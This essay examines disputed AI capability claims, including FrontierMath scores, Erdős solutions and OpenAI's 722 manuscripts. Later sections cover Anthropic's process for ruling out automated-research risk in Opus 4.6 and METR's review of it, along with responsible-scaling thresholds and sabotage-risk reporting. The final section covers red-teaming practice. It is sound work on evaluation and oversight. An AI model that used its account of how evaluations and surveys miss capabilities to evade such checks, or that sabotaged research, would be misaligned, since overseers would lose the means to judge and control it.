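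Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, a senior research manager at OpenAI, as saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing power while answering. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later pointed out that the announcement gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Most people seem to have remembered only the higher score. Glazer didn't know what produced it, and suggested extreme computing power, tools, a special harness or voting among several answers. He was fairly sure the public couldn't get such performance from the model.

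The first objections were about money. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public on the day of the announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the questions and the answers. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement publicly. It asked before launching the benchmark in November but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for the problems, but many didn't know. Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them.

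With access to the answers, OpenAI could have trained on them. According to Branford and Kraft, it had promised not to, but only verbally. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch hadn't verified it. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose answers OpenAI would not see. The deal removed a good reason for trusting the 25%, but Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that it "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Access to answers is not evidence of training on them, and the new problems would at least make a check possible.

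Epoch later ran that check on another OpenAI model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the ordinary problems whose answers OpenAI had, and 42% of those whose answers Epoch had kept back. On the hardest problems, it solved 25% of those OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch held out. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring, but the hidden sets are small. Epoch had kept back 53 of the 290 ordinary answers, so the first result is compatible with an advantage of up to about 25 percentage points on the problems whose answers OpenAI had. The results are also weak evidence about o3, an older model.

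The second objection came from a re-test. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025, and Epoch published its own result two days later. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the released model solved only about 10% of the problems, fewer than OpenAI had originally claimed. A gap of 15 points on sets this large is about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible causes of the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, and its score might come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. If the larger set contains the earlier one, the change of problems can't account for the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the 180 problems would have solved 45, and would score about 15% on the 290 even if it failed every added problem.

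The model had changed too. *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, in The Decoder, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation found the released o3 significantly worse on its reasoning tests than the December preview. This supports the explanation that OpenAI demonstrated one version and sold another, though it can't show how much of the FrontierMath gap came from the change in version and how much from computing power.

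OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been an accurate report of what it measured, but it was a poor guide for customers, who in practice learned this only from Epoch. A success is easier to recognise than a failure only if others can run the successful model, and they could not run the one that scored 25%.

### A corrected exam

The argument over o3 was about money, access and computing power, but the test also had a more basic fault, which became fully known only in 2026.

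Epoch AI added a harder tier of 50 problems, Tier 4, in July 2025. That October, it pooled more than 120 runs by various models, counting a problem as solved if any run solved it. It estimated that even with many more attempts, the models of the time would between them solve less than 70% of the problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. If a third of the problems had wrong answers or were unsolvable, a perfect mathematician would have scored around 67%, so errors in the problems may account for part of the ceiling Epoch estimated in October.

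In June, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Tier 4 kept 43 problems, two of them public. Models scored markedly higher on the new version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first, ahead of models from the company that had paid for the test.

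Scores on the hardest tier had been rising quickly even before the correction. Epoch AI gave xAI's Grok 4 a score of 2% in July 2025, the month the tier came out, though network errors and timeouts affected 8 of its 48 attempts. GPT-5.4 Pro, which Epoch AI tested before the model's release, reached 38%. By October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI was saying that performance on its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated and that it had expanded its tests on research problems.

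By then, the accuracy of o3's 25% score was only of historical interest. Nobody has published a run of the December model on the corrected problems, and it seems unlikely that anyone would pay for one now.

### Old solutions to Erdős problems

A claim that a model has discovered something new can't be checked against known answers, as FrontierMath results can, and the first question is often whether somebody else already knew it.

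In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on eleven others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, lists on a website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misinterpretation". When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed.

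Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared. "Found solutions" was true in the sense that GPT-5 had located them in existing papers, but hardly anyone would read it that way next to "previously unsolved". The dispute ended quickly because anyone could look up the papers. GPT-5's search was also useful. The mathematician Terence Tao regards searching scattered literature as one of the most immediate uses of AI in mathematics.

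AI did solve some Erdős problems soon after the claim was withdrawn. Bloom estimates that it had solved three to five fairly important ones by August 2026, according to Epoch AI. He and Epoch have since built a test that makes the original misunderstanding less likely. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on Bloom's site. To solve one, a model must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each model gets $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%.

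If a model translated a forgotten solution into Lean, the result could still count as a discovery under these rules. But the model would at least have to produce the whole argument, and anyone with a computer could check it.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its biology laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 software agents running Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a string of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to one of these genes and the gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned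 into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic called the new system ART.

Anthropic said its scientists had given only high-level direction and carried out the laboratory experiments. It acknowledged that nobody knew what ART does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* notes that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, found the results very interesting but pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing.

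Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published, but for three years they had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. In the Irish Times article *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre asked whether Anthropic had used that information to train later models. Anthropic answered that it knew of no previously published work on the system, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

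Both sides may be telling the truth. Mestre could have known about ART first, and Claude could have found it independently in the databases. Scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time, and Amodei mentioned that a Stanford team had described a comparable but distinct system. Dated manuscripts from Copenhagen could establish who came first, but evidence of whether Claude had learned anything from them would be in Anthropic's training data. On 9 October NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work.

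Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen group first entered its findings. If the older model also picked out ART, Claude would not have needed Mestre's help. A failure would prove little, since an older model might be worse at such searches. Outsiders couldn't run this test properly, because Anthropic didn't describe the exact prompts it used.

### 722 manuscripts

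In September 2026, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but didn't name them. Mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim without proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in computer science.

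International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI released the number of attempts along with the manuscripts, which developers rarely do with benchmarks, but it didn't release the prompts. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but didn't endorse the results.

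The first corrections came within a day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but that figure mostly reflects how much people had read by then, so it is not an estimate of the true error rate.

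Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each group has one main result, that leaves more than 200 for people to check by hand. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors, and had promised to keep earlier versions public when it corrected a result.

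For the other 42%, Lean settles whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the famous question, since a slightly stronger assumption can make a hard problem easy. They also have to find out whether the result is new, because Lean doesn't check that.

They may also not understand it. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the main results, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence because Sol is older and probably weaker at mathematics than the model that produced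 the result.

OpenAI also faced an accusation like Mestre's. In September it had claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A formal proof can't settle the dispute, because it would be equally valid whoever had the idea.

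Alpöge was involved in another claim in November, this time with Anthropic's model, Claude. Zvi says in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that the two had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, which Anthropic then used Claude to reduce to 76,000. Zvi is a commentator passing on the news, and a claim this large needs confirmation from specialists. Nobody could read 17.4 million lines, so any mathematicians who accepted the original version would have relied on a computer's check and their own reading of the statement being proved.

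### Why some arguments ended

Disputes ended fastest when outsiders could examine the evidence themselves. Anyone could download Maverick and see that it didn't behave like the second-best model in the world. The papers GPT-5 had found were available in libraries. Epoch needed only two days with the public version of o3 to show that customers weren't getting a model that scored 25%.

Disputes lasted longer when the evidence was inside the company. OpenAI could have run the December version of o3 on Epoch's 290 problems, and Anthropic could let an auditor search its training data for the Copenhagen group's findings. Unless companies run or allow such checks, outsiders have to decide whom to believe. Physicists told Collins that they, too, judged experiments partly by reputation. Bloom's objection to the Erdős claim also carried more weight because he ran the site that OpenAI had misread, but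 he could point to published papers that anyone could read.

Sometimes people stopped caring. When Epoch tested o3, newer OpenAI models were already doing better, and a year later a corrected version had replaced the benchmark. Developers release models so often that they can outlast many criticisms by waiting. This favours them, but it also limits the damage from a bad claim, because few buyers will be choosing the old model.

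The outcomes often settled less than people assumed. The discovery about Maverick showed which model had earned the rating, but not how much private testing had inflated it. Epoch's 10% score showed what the public could get from o3, but did not prove that OpenAI had misreported its own test. OpenAI's withdrawal of the Erdős posts did not settle whether its models could solve such problems, and within a year they began to do so.

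### How fame selects the cases

These disputes are well documented because they became famous, so they are a poor sample of capability claims in general. If 100 of 1,000 claims were false, and a famous dispute followed one in ten false claims but only one in a hundred true ones, there would be ten disputes about false claims and nine about true ones. Someone who studied only the disputes would think more than half of all claims were false, when the real figure was 10%.

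The numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible. Journalists have little reason to write about a score that someone reproduced. They have more reason to write about Meta and OpenAI than about a small developer, and about the hardest problems in mathematics than about the accuracy of a customer-service program. Objectors also need time, skill and an audience. Singh's team had a company's support, and Bloom already had a website that mathematicians knew.

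Smaller disputes can end before anyone has worked out what happened. The figures that OpenAI altered in Astra's launch post included a test score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fortune (2026) saw the score fall from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and stand at 83% the next day. OpenAI said that adjustments between a draft and the final version were normal, but these figures had changed after publication. The score fell and then partly recovered, which fits hurried correction at least as well as manipulation. To find out which it was, a researcher would have to examine the runs behind all three figures.

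For a fairer sample, researchers could draw a hundred claims at random from release announcements, try to check each one, and return a year later to see which had been corrected, repeated or forgotten. They would lack the access to check many of the claims, but they could then report how often they could not reach a verdict.

Even that sample would consist mostly of successes, since companies use announcements to report what their models can do. The disputes described here were also all about successes, so they provide no test of the prediction that people will argue longest over what models cannot do.

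## How a company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace a junior researcher, and concluded that it couldn't. Outsiders find it hard to check a claim that a model lacks a capability, but Anthropic published much of its reasoning. METR, the nonprofit that later had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, spent about two months reviewing that reasoning.

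Anthropic worries that models that can do AI research might speed up the development of further models so much that its risk assessment methods could no longer keep up. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic set the threshold for this capability at a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Once a model reached that threshold, the company had to protect it against theft to a certain standard, which it was already doing. The company also had to explain what could go wrong if the model pursued its own goals, and how it had reduced that risk.

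At Anthropic, a team called Takeoff Intel tested the model and wrote a report, and a second team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model had the dangerous capability. Anthropic also consulted outside experts on the results, but they had no vote.

### Why a failed test can rule out an ability

To rule out a dangerous capability, evaluators test the model on tasks that are easier than the capability itself. A model that could do a researcher's whole job could presumably also make a short piece of machine-learning code run faster, so a model that can't speed up the code can't do the job. Passing the test doesn't show that a model can do the job, because it may still be useless on a project that lasts a week.

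Suppose the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has reached the threshold. If it has, it will fail the test only 5% of the time, because of poor elicitation. If it hasn't, it will fail 90% of the time. After a failure, the chance that the model has reached the threshold is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.6%

If models improve so that 80% of those still below the threshold also pass the test, evaluators learn almost nothing when one of these newer models passes. The estimated chance that it is above the threshold rises only from 10% to about 12%.

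One set of tests that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6 consisted of small research projects like those its own staff had worked on. A score below 0.6 was supposed to rule out that the model could match an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The designer of the tests had set the 0.6 threshold by judgement, so even a numerical rule-out depended partly on someone's opinion.

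In another task, Opus 4.6 had to speed up low-level computing code. Anthropic regarded a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of an expert's work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup in an experimental harness, more than twice its result in the standard one. The standard result must therefore have been below 300-fold, and a team that had tried only that harness could have reported that the model failed.

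Opus 4.6 did fall just short on one automated test, the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 21.24 of them on average, and the threshold was 22.5. Anthropic used this test for a lower level of ability than doing a researcher's whole job, so on paper the failure supported ruling out the higher level. The company was wise not to rely on it. Later that month OpenAI reported serious faults in most of the difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks it had audited, and a test that rejects correct solutions understates a model's ability, which makes the model look safer than it is.

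For some tests, nobody knows what score would indicate a dangerous capability. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, wrote questions about unusual biology as a rough stand-in for the knowledge needed to develop new weapons. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset of the questions, and Opus 4.6 scored about 60% on the test. Anthropic can't say what score would be dangerous, so it doesn't treat the result as strong evidence either way. It also fears that if each model improves only slightly on the last, one could cross an important threshold unnoticed.

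Anthropic's staff also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, because they were short of time. Anthropic disclosed this and considered the risk small, since it had found no sign that the model had dangerous goals. But that finding also came from testing, so it couldn't be entirely independent of the problem.

### Sixteen members of staff

Because most of the automated tests no longer helped, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

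Some of those five had given inconsistent answers. For instance, a person might say that the model could replace a researcher but also that it couldn't manage a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, took a more pessimistic view of the model. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

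Following up contradictory answers is reasonable, and outsiders know about the five only because Anthropic published their first answers. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied that the model was dangerous. If one of the eleven had misread the question and wrongly implied that the model was not dangerous, nobody would have found out.

Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would be too many. It expected that a model at the threshold would get "many" positive answers from most parts of the company. If the five had stood by their answers, 31% of respondents would have said yes, and the two officials would still have had to decide whether that counted as "many".

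Anthropic then dropped the result's qualifiers. The system card gave the first answers and described the follow-up, but its summary mentioned only the final result. In the risk report it published the same month, Anthropic said simply that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It also dropped the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe improvements to the harness. The scientists Latour and Woolgar studied needed colleagues elsewhere to drop such words, but Anthropic dropped them itself within weeks.

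### What sixteen answers can show

Suppose that Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, and none had said yes. If a share p of all technical staff would say yes, the chance of getting 16 noes in a row is (1 − p)^16. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

With 95% confidence, up to 17% of the staff could still have believed that the model would soon replace a researcher. If one of the 16 people had said yes, the upper limit would have been 26%. The first answers, five of which were yes, are compatible with anything from 11% to 59%. To lower the limit to 1%, Anthropic would have needed about 300 people who all said no.

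The real sample wasn't random, because Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. It explained that heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate, but admitted that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well. The change also makes the survey harder to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic noted that staff reported smaller productivity gains than in previous surveys, which may only mean that it had asked different people.

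A larger problem is that the calculation only puts a limit on what staff believe, when the decision was about what the model can do. If everyone at Anthropic underestimated what Opus 4.6 could do in a better harness, a survey of the whole staff would give a precise but wrong answer. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread will come from differences between jobs, but it gives little confidence that people can measure such effects by introspection.

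### METR's review

Anthropic used the answers to its staff survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low". For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR received the survey questions and other unpublished material from Anthropic, including summaries of the follow-up conversations. The review's most damaging finding is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as fifteen who thought there was none.

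METR also thought the survey's wording favoured ruling out the capability. The survey opened with a statement that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, and the key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR classed these as minor issues, along with the small sample. It had no reason to believe anyone had put strong pressure on the five employees, though it warned that people may feel less free in a conversation than in a survey.

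METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most the model could do.

METR also raised objections that even a perfect survey would not have answered. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences. METR found this plausible but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Anthropic had also argued only that Opus 4.6 couldn't take over research completely, and METR pointed out that a model needn't replace every researcher to be dangerous. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

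METR agreed with the risk report's conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it judged the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, though METR didn't think it was enough by itself.

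This judgement about the model seems sensible, but it does little to support how Anthropic reached its decision. Much of METR's outside evidence didn't exist in February. Months of harmless use can show that a release was safe, but a company doesn't have that evidence when it decides whether to release. METR's labels may also make its review look milder than it is. It called flaws "critical" only if they would make it disagree with the conclusion. Since METR had other reasons to accept the conclusion, it could find the argument for it very weak without calling any of the flaws critical.

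### The terms of the review and a missing answer

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could ask for sensitive passages to be removed, but asked for none. It could also have vetoed the whole review. As a partial safeguard, METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing came out. METR described the arrangement as a pilot and wants future companies to have a right to redactions but not a veto.

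The unpublished material showed that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. Readers of the system card couldn't have known this. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the answer as a no. METR considered this inaccurate and suggested saying that 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one hadn't directly answered.

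On 27 April METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original criticised the risk report as it stood and listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version left out that criticism because METR assumed Anthropic would correct the count and restore the word "modest". Publishing both was a fair way to credit a correction without hiding the mistake. When METR (2026) announced the reviews on 8 May, it recommended that readers use the original and said it still expected Anthropic to revise the report.

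It is unclear whether Anthropic revised the risk report. The 26 May version of its public page of safety policy updates lists no revision of the report (Anthropic, 2026). But the page mainly records changes to the policy itself, so a corrected report might not appear there.

The correction wouldn't have changed the decision. It matters more to outsiders deciding what to trust, because the only people who could find the mistake had signed an agreement that let Anthropic stop them from publishing it.

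### The case for expert judgement

Anthropic could reasonably defend its approach by pointing to the limits of a fixed set of tasks. Such a set takes months to build, and new models may score near the maximum within a release or two. The tasks also have to be short and easy to score, whereas a researcher's job includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. Anthropic argued that observing a model's effect on real work inside the company might be quicker than building more tests and eventually more accurate. It also pointed out that experts already provide much of the evidence on other dangers, such as biological weapons.

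The staff's comments support this argument better than their votes do. They said that Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week's worth of junior work in less than a day with some help, but lacked taste in finding simple solutions, lost track of large bodies of code and didn't revise its plans well when it learned something new. No benchmark in the system card measured all of this. A reader who knows the work can weigh these comments, and other staff can check whether the next model still makes the same mistakes.

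Anthropic called this rule-out more tenuous than that of any previous model, and said it was in a "gray zone" where it couldn't tell how far the model was from the threshold. It also wrote a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. The policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the threshold, but when Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it had promised one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Because Anthropic had written the report and already met the security standard, a mistaken rule-out would have changed little in practice.

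Expert judgement is more useful when someone can check it. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. Anthropic could also keep the answers and check them after three months, when the period in the question has ended. If people who put the chance at 5% are usually right and people who put it at 40% are often wrong, their next answers will be more informative than a simple count of opinions.

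A company can also compare a new model with an earlier one, which takes less work. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded that the new model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This method is sensible if the company's decision about the earlier model was right. Otherwise the company repeats its mistake, and readers will not find the original argument in the new card.

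### From a junior researcher to a doubling of progress

Anthropic replaced its threshold while discussion of Opus 4.6 continued. A new version of its policy took effect on 24 February, and the company revised it several times in the following months. Under the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also reaches the threshold if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research.

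The second route requires progress at double the normal rate. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without a significant contribution from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

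The first wording of this rule referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in capabilities, and said that this didn't significantly change the policy. But in the February survey, the median employee had estimated that Opus 4.6 raised productivity by 100%. If the rule had referred to productivity, that estimate would have put the company at the threshold already. There is no sign that the survey result prompted the clarification, and METR's doubts about such estimates apply here too.

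The two readings differ greatly, as an example in the policy helps to show. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which together count as a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means making two such years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

If automation doubled the rate of progress in algorithms and computing power grew threefold as before, the combined gain in a year would be only 9 × 3 = 27, or one and a half times the normal rate, since 27 = 9^1.5. To reach 81 without faster growth in computing power, the company would need a 27-fold improvement in algorithms in a year, which is three times the usual rate. Researchers who work twice as fast may not even double the progress in algorithms, because they still have to wait for their experiments to run.

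Anthropic has good reason to prefer the new rule, because it concerns what the company fears and no model can saturate it. It also partly answers METR's objection that progress could speed up long before AI replaces everybody. But applying the rule requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have advanced without AI, which gets harder as its researchers get used to working with AI. In February the company estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. Under the rule, Anthropic can act if it expects a doubling. This matters because by the time a doubling shows up in several generations of models, the warning will be late.

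The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed too. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a published safety plan, but describes them as "no hard commitments". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In the policy, Anthropic also promises an outside review of its risk reports once a model reaches the threshold. But Anthropic decides when a model has reached it, so wrongly ruling out the capability could delay the review that might have caught the mistake.

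Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review earlier. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the Trust hadn't done so for the next risk report, in August 2026, and thought it should.

### A faster laboratory and a model nobody else can test

In its August report, Anthropic again concluded that its models were below the threshold. According to a summary on the trading site Webull (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. The company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. It rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February.

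A reader can tell from that step that Anthropic had become more worried, but not whether the risk had doubled or risen tenfold. In February the company wrote that its staff had not agreed on how likely such a catastrophe would be, even once AI could automate nearly all research.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos, its strongest released line, and didn't plan to release it. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger from automated research, because the model would do that research there. An unreleased model also has no record of months of public use without incident, which was the evidence that persuaded METR about Opus 4.6.

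In September Anthropic published a more direct measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The index is useful mainly because it can rise before progress doubles, but it doesn't measure acceleration. If Claude led 26% of the work and finished it instantly, and the rest took as long as before, all the work would be done only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking its work.

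A model that rates a project has to identify who made the important decisions, and it may rate other versions of itself too high or too low. Anthropic could have people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings. If their ratings matched the model's, the rise since February would be fairly convincing. Otherwise, some of the rise might come from a change in the rater, especially if Anthropic had switched to a newer rating model in that time.

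### OpenAI and the "Critical" level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. As Reuters reported, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it announced in a post called *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. It began releasing the model two days later, with safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced requests for help with hacking.

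In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a dangerous capability, so it avoided the hardest part of ruling one out, which is proving that the testers tried hard enough. Doubt was sufficient reason to tighten the controls. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it was no longer comfortable ruling out that the model needed them for biological risks. For Opus 4.6, it announced that the model had not crossed the threshold, despite the gray zone, and wrote the sabotage report it had promised. Saying "cannot rule out" instead would have made little practical difference, but someone who reads only the conclusion will form a firmer belief about the model.

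How easily the question can be settled also depends on the capability. One successful break-in can largely settle whether a model can hack, but no single demonstration shows that a model can do everything a junior researcher does. The argument about research ability may therefore continue until the model is already doing most of the research.

A company also has to set a threshold before it can decide whether a model has crossed it. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, its policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity. The model had saturated all of the company's current cyber tests, and on one of them, Cybench, it solved nearly every task at least once in 30 attempts. Anthropic reported this and promised harder tests and more monitoring, but it did not have to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's policy did have a cybersecurity threshold, so when its testers began to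 doubt that Astra was below it, the company had to say so or justify ruling out that Astra had reached it.

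## How red-team findings and human trials become claims

Developers use red-teaming and uplift trials, as well as scores and staff surveys, to make decisions about dangerous capabilities. In an uplift trial, volunteers attempt a hard task with or without a model's help. Involving people makes a test more like real use, but it also leaves more to judgement.

### From an instruction to a finding

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing model M, whether it gives dangerous medical advice. Someone at the company chose to test for that rather than, say, biased hiring decisions. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, four Microsoft researchers say that developers rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024). Their essay reports no new data. They compare red-teaming with the early days of social media, when companies let their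 own engineers judge what was harmful and often underestimated what women and minorities faced on their sites.

Next, the developer has to find testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, mostly from cybersecurity and from the departments that handle abuse of online services. For an early model, Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers without special training and told them to "make the AI behave badly". In 2023, over 2,000 volunteers tested several companies' models at DEF CON, a hacking conference. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people connected with red-teaming in China, including engineers, product managers and outsourced testers. A doctor testing M would spot a wrong dose that most crowdworkers would miss, but a crowdworker might ask questions more like a patient's.

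Testers also differ in how much time and access they get. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six public exercises, five of them run by developers. Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Two developers red-teamed for six or seven months before release, and experts sometimes received versions without safeguards. Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take days to produce may then go untested, and a tally of findings will mostly reflect what was easy to find.

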